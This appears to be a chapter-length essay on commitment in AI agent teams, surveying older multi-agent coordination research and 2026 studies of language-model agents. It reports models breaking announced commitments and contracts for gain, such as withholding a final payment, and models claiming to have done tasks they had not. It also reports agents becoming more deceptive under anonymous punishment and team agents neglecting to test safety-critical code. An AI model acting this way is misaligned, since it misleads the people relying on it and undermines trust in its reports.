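Answerability can also fail inside a team if every member leaves a problem to somebody else. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this with teams of Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams*. A manager divided a programming job among eight coders, all running on the same model, and the researchers compared the result with a single agent's work.

One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about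 35 points with two other models, but only 5 and 1 with the remaining two. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they found a problem, they were also less likely to try to fix it. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, averaged across models, and how much of that improvement remained after the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs.

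| Arrangement | Improvement in share of cases caught | Improvement left after accounting for these behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not significant) | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

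The manager made one of the coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. These results count against the idea that shared answerability is enough. In a joint commitment among nine partners, each has the standing to object when something goes wrong, but each may wait for another to do so.

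The evidence about why a lead helped is less certain than the evidence that it did. Another Claude model identified the behaviours by reading transcripts, with information about how well each program had performed, which could have influenced its judgments. In the news task, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly, consistently accounting for part of it with only one model. A lead alone also gave uneven results with two of the five models on the sepsis task.

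These agents did not defect in the usual sense, because they did their assigned parts and gained nothing by ignoring the rest. No one threatened the lead with a rebuke either. The lead helped by having a clear duty and the power to act on it before the damage was done, which is different from having to answer for the damage afterwards.

### The agent or its owner?

An owner or developer can pay compensation, withdraw a faulty system and retrain it, which an agent cannot do. It also has money and a reputation to lose. California already bars developers and users from relying on an AI system's autonomy as a defence in itself.

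But this gives developers little reason to prevent small lapses. If a broken promise costs a user €20 and only one user in a hundred obtains compensation, the developer pays an average of 20 cents per broken promise. Unless its reputation is also at stake, it has no financial reason to spend more than that to prevent each one. The owner is also rarely present when a partner needs an explanation.

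Suppose Ines books a removal service through its AI agent, which then drops her for a customer who pays more. The company can refund her next week, and it may change how the agent treats bookings if enough customers demand refunds, but her table still won't be moved tonight. An agent that had to account for its decisions could tell her at once that it had cancelled and why, and find her another mover. She would still need the company, because the agent might give a false reason and only someone with access to its records could check.

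## Do artificial teams work better with explicit commitment rules?

The removal company's agent can't tell Ines at once that it has cancelled unless its program includes a rule for doing so. Researchers began writing such rules around 1990 for teams of programs that had to share work while conditions changed. These programs were far simpler than today's language-model agents, but their designers could change a single commitment rule and measure the effect, which is hard to do with people.

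### The joint persistent goal

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed an influential version of the rule with colleagues. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, sets out their definition of a *joint persistent goal*, which in plain terms works like this:

1. The members of a team all believe that something is not yet done, and all want it done.
2. Each keeps this goal until the team mutually believes that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. It becomes irrelevant when the reason for pursuing it no longer holds.
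3. A member who privately reaches one of these conclusions can stop pursuing the goal, but must then make the conclusion known to the rest of the team.

All of this must be mutually known. In a program, a "belief" or a "goal" can be an entry in memory that affects what the program does next. A program can therefore have a functional commitment, an internal state that resists reconsideration, guides action and makes the program give notice if it drops the commitment. This may or may not count as genuine commitment.

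Suppose Karl sees that the table is too wide for the door at the top of the stairs. Under this rule he can stop lifting, but he has to tell Ines why. The concert ticket doesn't allow him to stop, because the table can still go up and Ines still needs it there. If they had taken on the job only for as long as both had nothing better to do, the ticket would make the goal irrelevant, and Karl would only have to tell Ines so.

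The rule requires notice, which is also what most survey respondents thought a walker who leaves owes a companion. It does not mention permission or anyone's standing to rebuke.

A team sets up a joint persistent goal by exchanging a request and confirmations, much like "Shall we?" and "Yes, let's". A single refusal prevents the goal from forming. But some duties begin with the request. Once Ines has asked, she must tell Karl if she discovers that the table won't fit, and she must ask again if he didn't hear her.

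### When to reconsider

Cohen and Levesque's definition of commitment includes the conditions for giving it up. Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and conventions*, separates the two. A *commitment* is a pledge to follow a course of action, and a *convention* is a rule for when to reassess that pledge and what to do then. Designers can therefore change the convention without changing the commitment. One agent might drop a goal as soon as it looks impossible, while another pursues it to the end regardless. Cohen and Levesque's original definition does not allow this variation.

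Jennings also proposes that every method of coordination reduces to commitments and conventions. He supports this by redescribing three other methods in those terms. His redescriptions show that the vocabulary is flexible, but not that agents using those methods would work better with explicit commitments.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff tested how firmly a single agent should stick to its plans. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points at holes that appear and vanish. A "bold" agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step. The bold agent did better when the grid changed slowly, because it spent less time deliberating, but the cautious agent did better when the grid changed quickly, because it gave up on holes that had vanished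 and took advantage of new ones.

An invented example shows why the advantage switches. Suppose a job takes ten minutes and may become pointless at any time. An agent can work straight through, or it can take six seconds before each minute of work to check whether the job is still worth doing. Either way, it starts a new job as soon as it finishes or abandons the old one.

| Chance per minute of work that the job becomes pointless | Useful jobs per 100 minutes without checking | Useful jobs per 100 minutes with checking |
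|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 4.8 |

Persistence therefore does not always help an agent, even when nobody is tempting it to abandon its goal. But the Tileworld agent worked alone. In a team, an agent that sensibly gives up can leave the others working on something it already knows is pointless.

### Finding faults in a power network

Jennings (1992), in *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments*, reports that this happened in software for managing an electricity network in northern Spain. Agents kept pursuing goals that a teammate knew were obsolete, put aside tasks without telling whoever had requested them, and waited for results that were never going to come.

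His remedy, *joint responsibility*, extends the joint persistent goal to the team's plan, because a team may still want to find a fault after its agreed method has stopped working. *Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments* (Jennings and Mamdani, 1999, reprinted from a 1992 conference paper) describes the rule as a loop. Each agent does its agreed tasks at the agreed times and keeps checking whether the commitment still makes sense. If it doesn't, the agent suspends its own part, looks for a remedy and tells the others what went wrong and what it proposes.

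Jennings tested the rule in a simulation with three agents. One monitored the network, another diagnosed which component had failed, and a third worked out which area had lost power. He compared three ways of organising them:

| Group | Agrees on a joint plan | Tells the others when the work becomes pointless |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Yes | Yes |
| Implicit | No | Only if the news is something it would send them anyway |
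| Selfish | Yes | No |

He then varied the chance that something would undermine the joint work, from 0 to 100%, and averaged the results over 100 runs. He measured wasted effort as the number of processing cycles between the problem arising and an agent stopping work. The responsible group wasted significantly less effort than the other two, and the selfish group wasted the most. The responsible group's advantage grew as problems became more likely.

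In false alarms, the waste came from an agent that kept working because it hadn't been told the fault was gone. The monitoring agent checked the network in rounds of seven cycles, so it could take a few cycles to notice that a fault had been only temporary. In the responsible group, it then sent the others a message, which reached them one cycle later, and they stopped. In the selfish group, the monitoring agent stopped without telling the diagnosing agent, which carried on to the end of a job that took 68 cycles in all.

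The implicit group handled false alarms as well as the responsible one, because its monitoring agent routinely reported changes in the state of the network. It did worse when the problem lay inside one agent's work. If the diagnosing agent had too little data to reach an answer, it stopped without telling anyone, and the monitoring agent would have gone on forever. Jennings had to add a time limit of 80 cycles to end the simulation.

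The selfish agents had made the same agreement as the responsible ones, but had no duty to report problems. They did worse than agents that had no agreement but still shared routine news. This follows partly from the design, since an agent that is told its work is pointless will stop sooner than one that isn't. The experiment is more useful for showing how much effort agents can waste when problems go unreported, and which kinds of news they fail to pass on through ordinary information-sharing.

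Another of Jennings's tests more closely resembles Karl's phone call. He gave the agents short extra tasks at random times, some of them more important than their part in the joint work. Agents in both the responsible and implicit groups put off joint tasks to do the more important ones. Responsible agents told their partners about the delay, so the partners could do something else in the meantime. In the implicit group, the partners sat idle, so the joint work took more time and effort.

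These distractions could still divert the responsible agents, because each task had a priority score and a new task could displace an earlier commitment if it scored higher. In Jennings's sample settings, a task gained 10 points if it was part of a joint action and 5 if it was purely local. If Karl worked this way, his agreement with Ines would raise the table's priority, but he would still choose a concert that scored higher. He would tell her about the delay and give her a new time.

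Making agreements also took time. With the shortest message delay, the responsible group began its joint work at cycle 19, while the first agent in the implicit group began at cycle 7. When each message took 15 cycles to arrive, the responsible group did not start until cycle 131. Jennings concludes that this overhead may be too high where joint work rarely runs into difficulty. Most of the delay came from planning every task from scratch, so a team that had agreed on its roles beforehand could avoid much of it.

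### The helicopters that waited

Tambe faced similar problems with larger teams. His programs flew simulated helicopters in military training exercises, and at first he coordinated them with special instructions for each situation. In demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996, these instructions failed in ways that nobody had foreseen:

- A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position.
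- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.
- One pilot processed its orders before the others and set off without them.
- A scout that was the only survivor of its company scouted the battle position anyway, then waited for the others to advance.

Tambe replaced the special instructions with STEAM, a set of 283 general rules based largely on joint persistent goals. The pilots now had to confirm a team activity before starting it, and could end it only by updating the team's mutual beliefs. The commander therefore had to tell its company that the engagement was over.

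STEAM also recorded how each activity depended on its members' roles. For example, the activity of waiting for a scouting report needed both scouts and helicopters that waited for the scouts. If the only scout crashed, the others could infer that the activity was impossible and go home. If the orders had not assigned a scout, another subteam could volunteer, provided its existing duties were not critical. It announced the change to the team, then dropped any duties that conflicted with its new role.

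In benchmark runs, STEAM avoided almost all the earlier failures. Teams using it took part in about ten exercises, and expert pilots rated the teams favourably. Tambe reused all 283 STEAM rules unchanged for a second helicopter team, with up to 16 members. He reused only 38% of them for a team of simulated footballers, which had trouble recognising what other players were doing.

This is good evidence that the whole system was useful, but weaker evidence about the commitment rules in particular, because Tambe did not switch those rules off while keeping the role monitoring and repairs. That matters in cases like the scout's crash, where a rule that tells members to report problems could not help because the only member that knew about the crash could no longer report it.

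Keeping everyone informed can also be expensive. STEAM therefore sends a message that an activity is over only if

τ × C_mt > C_c,

where τ is the probability that teammates do not already know, C_mt is the cost of the resulting confusion and C_c is the cost of the message. Suppose a message costs 1 point and there is a 10% chance that the others have missed some event. If confusion over a waypoint would cost the team 4 points, the expected loss is 0.4 and silence is better. If missing an enemy tank would cost 50, the expected loss is 5 and the pilot should report it.

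Tambe compared this policy with two others in teams of four helicopters, under six sets of conditions that differed in factors such as visibility and the cost of messages. The selective team completed its mission in all six. A team that always communicated did too, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. A team that communicated only when the stakes were high got stuck on the way to the battle position, even in normal conditions.

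In the second helicopter task, the team that sent the fewest messages managed with only one or two until Tambe made some of the helicopters late for their rendezvous. As with the power network, sparse communication worked as long as everything went to plan.

### Newer logics and contracts

*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) represents commitments as shapes, which makes it possible to state more precisely who is committed to whom. A point stands for one agent's commitments, a line for those that two agents share, and a filled triangle for those that three agents share.

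In their example, Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party through a group chat. If Carla says she can't come, she is committed to staying away and cannot complain if she turns up and there is no room for her. If she never replies, she has no commitment either way. If each pair privately agrees to come, the result is three lines but no filled triangle. Each person has a commitment to each of the others, but the three have no joint commitment as a group.

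A second version of the logic represents how agents make, change and cancel commitments. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana prove that both versions are sound and complete, so each version's rules derive exactly the statements that hold in all its models. Designers could use a logic like this to check what a team's agreements imply.

The logic would be less help in judging whether members will keep their joint commitments. It treats a group as jointly committed to something only if its members have arranged their choices so that it comes about. If Marta and José don't reach the bank, then under this logic they were never jointly committed to getting there. Gilbert would say that they had a joint commitment and failed to honour it, which is the case that matters most to anyone relying on a partner.

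*Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) takes a more practical approach to teams that combine language-model agents with people. It builds on an international standard for specifying business systems, in which agents and people fill defined roles under a contract. A "burden" token represents each obligation, and other tokens represent permissions and prohibitions. An agent can pass a burden to another, and the system records every transfer. If Karl sent his brother to carry the table in his place, the record would show that Karl had passed the job to his brother.

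The system can also detect when an agent breaks a rule, and the framework requires that the agent's actions be traceable to the people responsible. Part of the commitment is therefore held outside the agent. If a program lost its own record of a promise, the system would still record the burden, and others could act on it. Milosevic and Rabhi's case study shows how designers could assign and trace duties when matching patients with clinical trials, but measuring the effect on reliability would require a comparison with a similar team that had no tokens.

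### Little to gain by leaving

The older programs worked better with explicit commitment rules, though these rules need not count as genuine commitment. For these teams, much of the benefit came from keeping shared goals and plans up to date, and functional commitments were enough for that. The power-network agents did not have to feel loyalty, understand what they owed each other or fear a rebuke.

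But the agents' designers had also given them a common purpose. A helicopter that flew home alone gained nothing by abandoning its company. Even Jennings's selfish agents saved only the effort of sending a message, and the work they stopped had already become pointless. None of these agents faced the farmers' problem, in which one partner does better by leaving after the other has helped.

If the agents had different owners, their interests could conflict. An owner who gains whenever their agent defects has a reason to remove the commitment rule or give outside offers a higher priority. The owner could even keep the rule and have the agent lie. A joint persistent goal lets a member stop once it believes the goal is impossible, and its partners may be unable to check that belief. If José complained about his knee halfway to the bank, as he plans to, Marta could not distinguish his complaint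 from the notice that the rule requires.

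## Do language-model agents keep their agreements?

A language-model agent uses a language model to plan, exchange messages and operate other software. Because it takes instructions in ordinary language, an owner who wants it to defect may no longer need to rewrite its commitment rules. Telling it to "get the best price" might be enough. The agent also makes promises in ordinary language, usually without a rule like the joint persistent goal that determines what it must do next. In 2026, several research teams tested whether such agents keep their promises.

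Suppose the removal company's agent tells Ines that a van will come at six, and none comes. There are at least three possible explanations:

- *It never committed itself.* The agent sent the message but never planned to provide a van.
- *It lacked the means.* The agent had no access to the booking system, so it could not have sent one.
- *It abandoned its commitment under temptation.* The agent booked a van for Ines, then gave it to a customer who offered more.

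A fine might deter the third failure, but it wouldn't prevent the second, which calls for a booking tool or an honest refusal. Experimenters often count all three as broken promises. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) uses a narrower category, "agreement abandonment", for an agent that publicly commits to something specific enough for a partner to rely on, then does something else without warning the partner or renegotiating. This category still includes agents that never intended to keep the commitment.

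### Announcements in one-shot games

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six one-round games. In each scenario, they told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would do. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two sizes of Qwen3. On average, models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for the smaller Qwen3 to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

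The researchers assigned these announcements to the models, so that every model would face the same opportunities, and told the models to maximise their payoffs. A model that did only this would ignore its own announcement, which has no effect on which action has the highest payoff. If every announcement came up equally often, the model's choice would match it by chance half the time in the three games with two possible actions and one time in six in the three games with six, so the model would deviate in two thirds of scenarios overall. GPT-5-mini deviated in 66.7% at every group size. The average across models is ten points lower, which suggests that some of them gave weight to their announcements even though the prompt gave them no reason to.

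Some deviations also counted as harmless. In one game, each player loses $5 if nobody volunteers for a chore, while anyone who leaves it to a volunteer gains $1. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, one can drop out at no cost to the others. Models took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4% of the opportunities to gain by harming it. This classification assumes that everyone else keeps their word. If both volunteers drop out because each expects the other to do the chore, everyone loses $5.

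When models broke their announcements, most usually did not acknowledge it in their reasoning, according to GPT-5.1, which rated the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a missing acknowledgement is weak evidence that the model had overlooked its announcement. The experiment mainly measures whether telling a model that it has announced something leads it to act accordingly. It provides little evidence about abandoning commitments, because the models may never have adopted any.

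### Plans behind the announcements

A companion experiment in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let agents choose their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, took turns making their announcements, saw them all and then acted. Some groups consisted of copies of one model (GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6), and others mixed two models.

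In the single-model groups, the share of broken announcements varied widely by game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all its announcements in a game that rewards everyone according to the group's lowest effort, but broke 61.9% in the volunteering game. Llama-4-Maverick's share ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across games. A model's record in one situation may therefore not reliably predict what it will do in another.

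Where agents broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in their private plans. These agents resemble Marta and José, who agreed to walk to the bank while each secretly planned to stop halfway. This is the first kind of failure, although a written plan may not reflect what produced the model's choice. In the volunteering game, however, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaches. It may have backed out after seeing another agent announce that it would volunteer.

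Breaking an announcement could even help the other players. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4% of their announcements and still earned about 3 points each. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of theirs but ordered the expensive dish, so they earned only 2 points each.

Some agents became more truthful with experience. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. The agents rated their trust in one another after each round, so reputation may explain the change. But an agent can also become more truthful by announcing that it will be selfish. In the mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first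 round and lasted for all ten.

### Promises without the means

An agent that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way of running again until the user writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five models 293 requests for later action, such as reminding someone to pay the rent or reporting when a program finished running. When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do later, four small open models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B) failed in 45.9% of their responses, either promising something impossible or claiming to have done it already. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, though it also judged its own responses.

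Telling the small models that they could not act between messages cut their failures nearly in half, but it made no difference when they had a scheduling tool. The problem then was that models promised reminders without using the tool to set them, which all five models sometimes did. Such an agent could keep its promise but lacks even a functional commitment, because nothing it has done will bring about the reminder. Firmer instructions to use the tool or refuse prevented more of these failures, but also led the models to refuse more requests they could have carried out. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the faulty ones prevented even more failures, with fewer unnecessary refusals.

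An agent that breaks an agreement may have run out of resources rather than acted in bad faith. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents had to cross a board of red and blue squares, paying for each square with a chip of its colour. Each agent had chips of only one colour, so many pairs had to promise to pay for each other's moves. On average, agents failed to pay 32% of the time, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. The study also tested GPT-4.1, two versions of Llama 4 and Qwen-3-235B. The figures combine agents that refused to pay with agents that had already spent their chips.

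### Losing track of who is owed what

Agents can also drop promises that they could keep and gain nothing by breaking. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, placed an assistant in a simulated office chat, where it promised a colleague that it would do something later, such as book a room once the agenda was final. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 64% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, GPT-6 Luna 36% and GPT-6.1 Sol 17%. Some of these failures came from one task that left out information the agent needed.

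The researchers then varied who tried to cancel the promise. Under their definition, as under Gilbert's, a bystander cannot release the agent. But when a colleague with no say in the matter told the agent not to bother, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise 83% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B 89%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B made the opposite mistake in 69% of runs, acknowledging that the right person had cancelled the promise but carrying out the task anyway a few messages later.

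A paragraph explaining who may cancel a promise largely stopped the larger models from obeying bystanders, but it did not stop the smaller ones from carrying out cancelled promises. To avoid that mistake, most models also needed a written record of their commitments. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose from 49% with the paragraph alone to 83% with the record added. The record serves much the same purpose as the burden tokens described earlier.

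GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are the newest models in any of these experiments, but neither of the two experiments that used them rewarded breaking a promise. The newest models tested with such a reward were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Breaking a contract for profit

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested those three models in a simulated catering business called ContractSim. A customer makes payments in six separate weeks, and a supplier buys ingredients and delivers meals in the five weeks between them. Ingredients can spoil or rise in price, so a supplier may fail through bad luck. The researchers compared the models with three calculated benchmarks:

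- A *complier* earns as much as it can while keeping to the contract, even if the other side breaks it.
- An *exploiter* does whatever pays best against a complier. In this game, it pays or delivers nothing.
- A *conditional complier* keeps to the contract until it sees the other side break it, then stops paying or delivering.

The conditional complier keeps a contract until its partner breaks it, like the farmer who helps until the other fails to. This makes it a useful test partner, because an agent that breaks a contract with it cannot be retaliating.

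Pairs of models also negotiated contracts and reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. To measure performance, however, the researchers gave new agents 180 ready-made contracts, presented as binding, and told them to maximise their own payoffs. Agents might behave differently under contracts they had negotiated themselves. The table shows how often each model was the first to break its contract with a conditional complier.

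| Role | Agent | Contracts broken first | Deliberate share of classified breaches | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 347 |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 356 |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 366 |
| Customer | Conditional complier | 0% | – | 344 |
| Supplier | Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 89% | 54 |
| Supplier | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 28% | 41 |
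| Supplier | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 50% | 55 |
| Supplier | Conditional complier | 3% | – | 49 |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until it had received all the meals, then withheld the last payment. By then the supplier had nothing left to withhold in return, as in the last harvest before Ben sells his farm. The model paid correctly in 83% of the weeks when the supplier had not yet breached the agreement, so anyone judging it by its usual behaviour would have thought it fairly reliable.

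The models broke contracts for different reasons. Most of Gemini's breaches as a supplier were planning failures, in which it meant to comply but ran out of ingredients or money. It deliberately broke only about 4% of its contracts in that role. Claude Opus 5 more often stopped delivering because the remaining payments would not cover its costs, which is the clearest case of abandoning a commitment under temptation. GPT-5.6 Sol may have planned from the start to keep the last payment. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the breaches from each agent's reasoning in the week of the breach, so the classification cannot rule this out. It also excludes 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer because they had no usable reasoning.

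Agents broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet as when they were hard, but the story affected how often they did so. The researchers changed the catering business into a hotel-cleaning service and then an AI-hosting company, keeping the rules the same and multiplying all sums of money by 100 or 1,000. Across both roles and all the benchmark partners, Claude Opus 5 was the first to break a contract in 32% of catering games, 44% of cleaning games and 57% of hosting games. A partner who had correctly calculated Claude's incentives could still have misjudged its reliability.

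### Cooperating without an agreement

Agents often cooperate when nobody has promised anything. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents could contribute to a shared fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of its target, a disaster might wipe out everyone's savings. The five models tested were Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of them contributed about an equal share whenever there was any risk. Four of the five even contributed when there was no risk, although this could only cost them money.

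This is unusually steady but merely cooperative behaviour, more like a habit than a response to partners. In groups that combined two models, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round could leave the fund short after everyone else had paid their exact share. This weakness would not appear in a group of copies of one model that all follow the same habit.

Other agents cooperate less as they see more of the past. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew longer in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see the last two rounds, but in only 20.6% when it could see the last eighty. The researchers restored much of the lost cooperation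 by replacing the real history with an invented, cooperative one of the same length. A long history keeps old defections in view, so agents may keep retaliating after a partner has returned to cooperation.

The seven models had made no promises, so the decline shows trouble restoring cooperation, not broken agreements. Communication may help. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), one type of agent returned to cooperation after 22% of mutual defections when agents could exchange messages, compared with 9% when they could not. The game sometimes changed an agent's move by accident, and a message could help the agent's partner recognise the mistake.

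### Promises, instructions, reputation and enforcement

None of these experiments keeps the temptation the same and changes only whether the agents have made an agreement, as Winter and Tomasello did with children. The closest is *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), in which groups of five agents played a public goods game with and without messages. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Public messages raised average cooperation from 59% to 92%, while private messages alone raised it to 70%. The effect of promises alone could be much smaller, because agents could also suggest, appeal or threaten, and the researchers counted a contribution of even one token out of 20 as cooperation. Qwen Plus made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them.

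Instructions had a large effect in ContractSim. When Sajja and colleagues told agents not to be the first to break a contract, or that they were in a repeated game and might lose future business, the rate of first breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both instructions, customers earned little more than the conditional complier, and suppliers earned substantially less. The game was no more repeated than before, so the effect of the second instruction shows that agents respond to being told about reputation. Instructions can also reduce cooperation. After Huynh and colleagues told agents that only their own payoff mattered, most models contributed less to the fund when there was no risk. Ines usually cannot see what the removal company has told its agent, so she may not know which kind of instruction it is following.

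Real repetition gives less dependable protection. *CoopEval* (2026), by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, compared several ways of encouraging cooperation among six models, including Google's Gemini 3 models. All six models always defected in one-shot dilemmas. Repeating the game with the same partner helped, but the benefit shrank sharply when partners changed. The most effective arrangements were contracts that tied payments to each agent's actions, and mediators to which agents could delegate their decisions. A mediator can cooperate on an agent's behalf only if the other agents have delegated too, which removes the risk of cooperating alone.

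Punishment has a less certain effect. Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3 contributed in 16% of rounds in groups without a manager and in all rounds when a manager could punish or reward group members. But only the agents with a manager could talk, and in another experiment communication alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%. Their comparison of mixed groups is fairer because all the agents could talk. Removing an elected manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in groups that included Qwen Plus, but by only half a point in the group that did not. When managers punished anonymously, most models became more deceptive, though GPT-4o's deception rate rose only from 0% to 2.4%.

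Automatic enforcement prevents some breaches without making agents any more willing to keep their agreements. In one version of the board game, Wyse and colleagues turned the agents' agreements into code that transferred the chips as soon as a partner needed them. An agent that had run out of chips scored zero. With these contracts, the agents' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games, compared with 61% without a contract.

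When a judging model instead enforced agreements written in ordinary language, both agents reached the goal in only 46% of those games. These contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, and on average neither kind covered quite enough to finish. But agents with ordinary-language contracts arranged fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often saying that the contract already provided for them.

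## Is an AI agent committed whenever saying so predicts its behaviour?

Sajja and colleagues could count the contracts that language-model agents broke without deciding whether the agents had ever been committed to them. Ines may want to know more before she relies on the removal company's agent. The agent's message that a van will come at six could express a commitment, or it could only be text that is usually followed by a van arriving. Interpretationists hold that the agent has an attitude such as an intention if and only if attributing it explains and predicts the agent's behaviour well, and some would extend this to commitments. Realists about commitment require something more, such as a certain inner state or an understanding of what it is to be bound.

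### The case for interpretationism

Interpretationism owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *The AI-Stance*, by Strasser and Wilby, sets out the three "stances" that Dennett thinks we can take to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them. Someone playing a chess computer can expect it to protect its queen without knowing anything about its circuits.

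The intentional stance lets us see patterns that we would miss with the other stances. A physicist who could follow every particle in Karl's body might predict where his hands will be at seven o'clock, but would need a new calculation to work out whether Karl would have taken the bus if his car had broken down. A neighbour who assumes that Karl intends to help Ines can quickly predict that he will turn up whether or not his car breaks down. If Karl's behaviour fits this pattern in all such cases, it is hard to name a further fact that could make it false that he intends to help.

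In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald add that ancient people correctly attributed beliefs and intentions to each other despite mistaken ideas about the body. Aliens could plausibly have intentions too, even if their internal workings were nothing like ours. Interpretationists can easily explain both points, because they don't think beliefs and intentions require any particular internal mechanism.

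Not every attribution is acceptable. Lederman and Mahowald give three criteria for a good one:

- *Accuracy.* Its predictions are mostly right.
- *Power.* It makes predictions for many different circumstances, which we can specify independently.
- *Tractability.* People can work out its predictions easily.

Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help predict when it will fall, since the only evidence of this desire is the fall itself. ELIZA, an early chatbot, may fool someone for an hour, but treating it as a table of stored responses predicts its mistakes better than attributing desires to it.

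Language models do much better by these criteria. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of these answers would refer to the model's training and its billions of parameters, but nobody could use it to predict the next answer. We can predict most of the answers by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. Attributing beliefs can help even when the model makes things up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the attribution would stop being useful, and an interpretationist would withdraw it.

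Lederman and Mahowald say this follows if interpretationism is true. They do not claim that language models are conscious, and they point out that many philosophers would attribute beliefs and intentions to spiders and fish.

### From intentions to commitments

Lederman and Mahowald discuss beliefs, desires and intentions, but not commitments. An interpretationist who wants to attribute a commitment has to show that it predicts something that a simpler attitude does not. In the case of the removal company's agent, the extra predictions might look like this:

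| What Ines attributes to the agent | What she can expect in addition |
|---|---|
| An intention to send a van at six | It books a van, and finds another if the first breaks down |
| A personal commitment to send it | It keeps the booking when a somewhat better offer comes in |
| A commitment to Ines | It warns her of problems, lets only her cancel, and tries to make up for a failure |
| A joint commitment with Ines | It also expects her to do her part, such as clearing the hall, and objects if she does not |

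Calling an agent committed must also describe its behaviour better than the alternatives do. When GPT-5.6 Sol paid for every meal delivery but withheld the last payment, "it pays while the supplier still has something to withhold" was a better description than "it is committed to the contract". An agent whose owner has told it never to break a contract first is harder to classify. "It follows its owner's instructions" and "it is committed to Ines" predict the same behaviour until the owner changes the instructions, so Ines can't tell which description is right before then.

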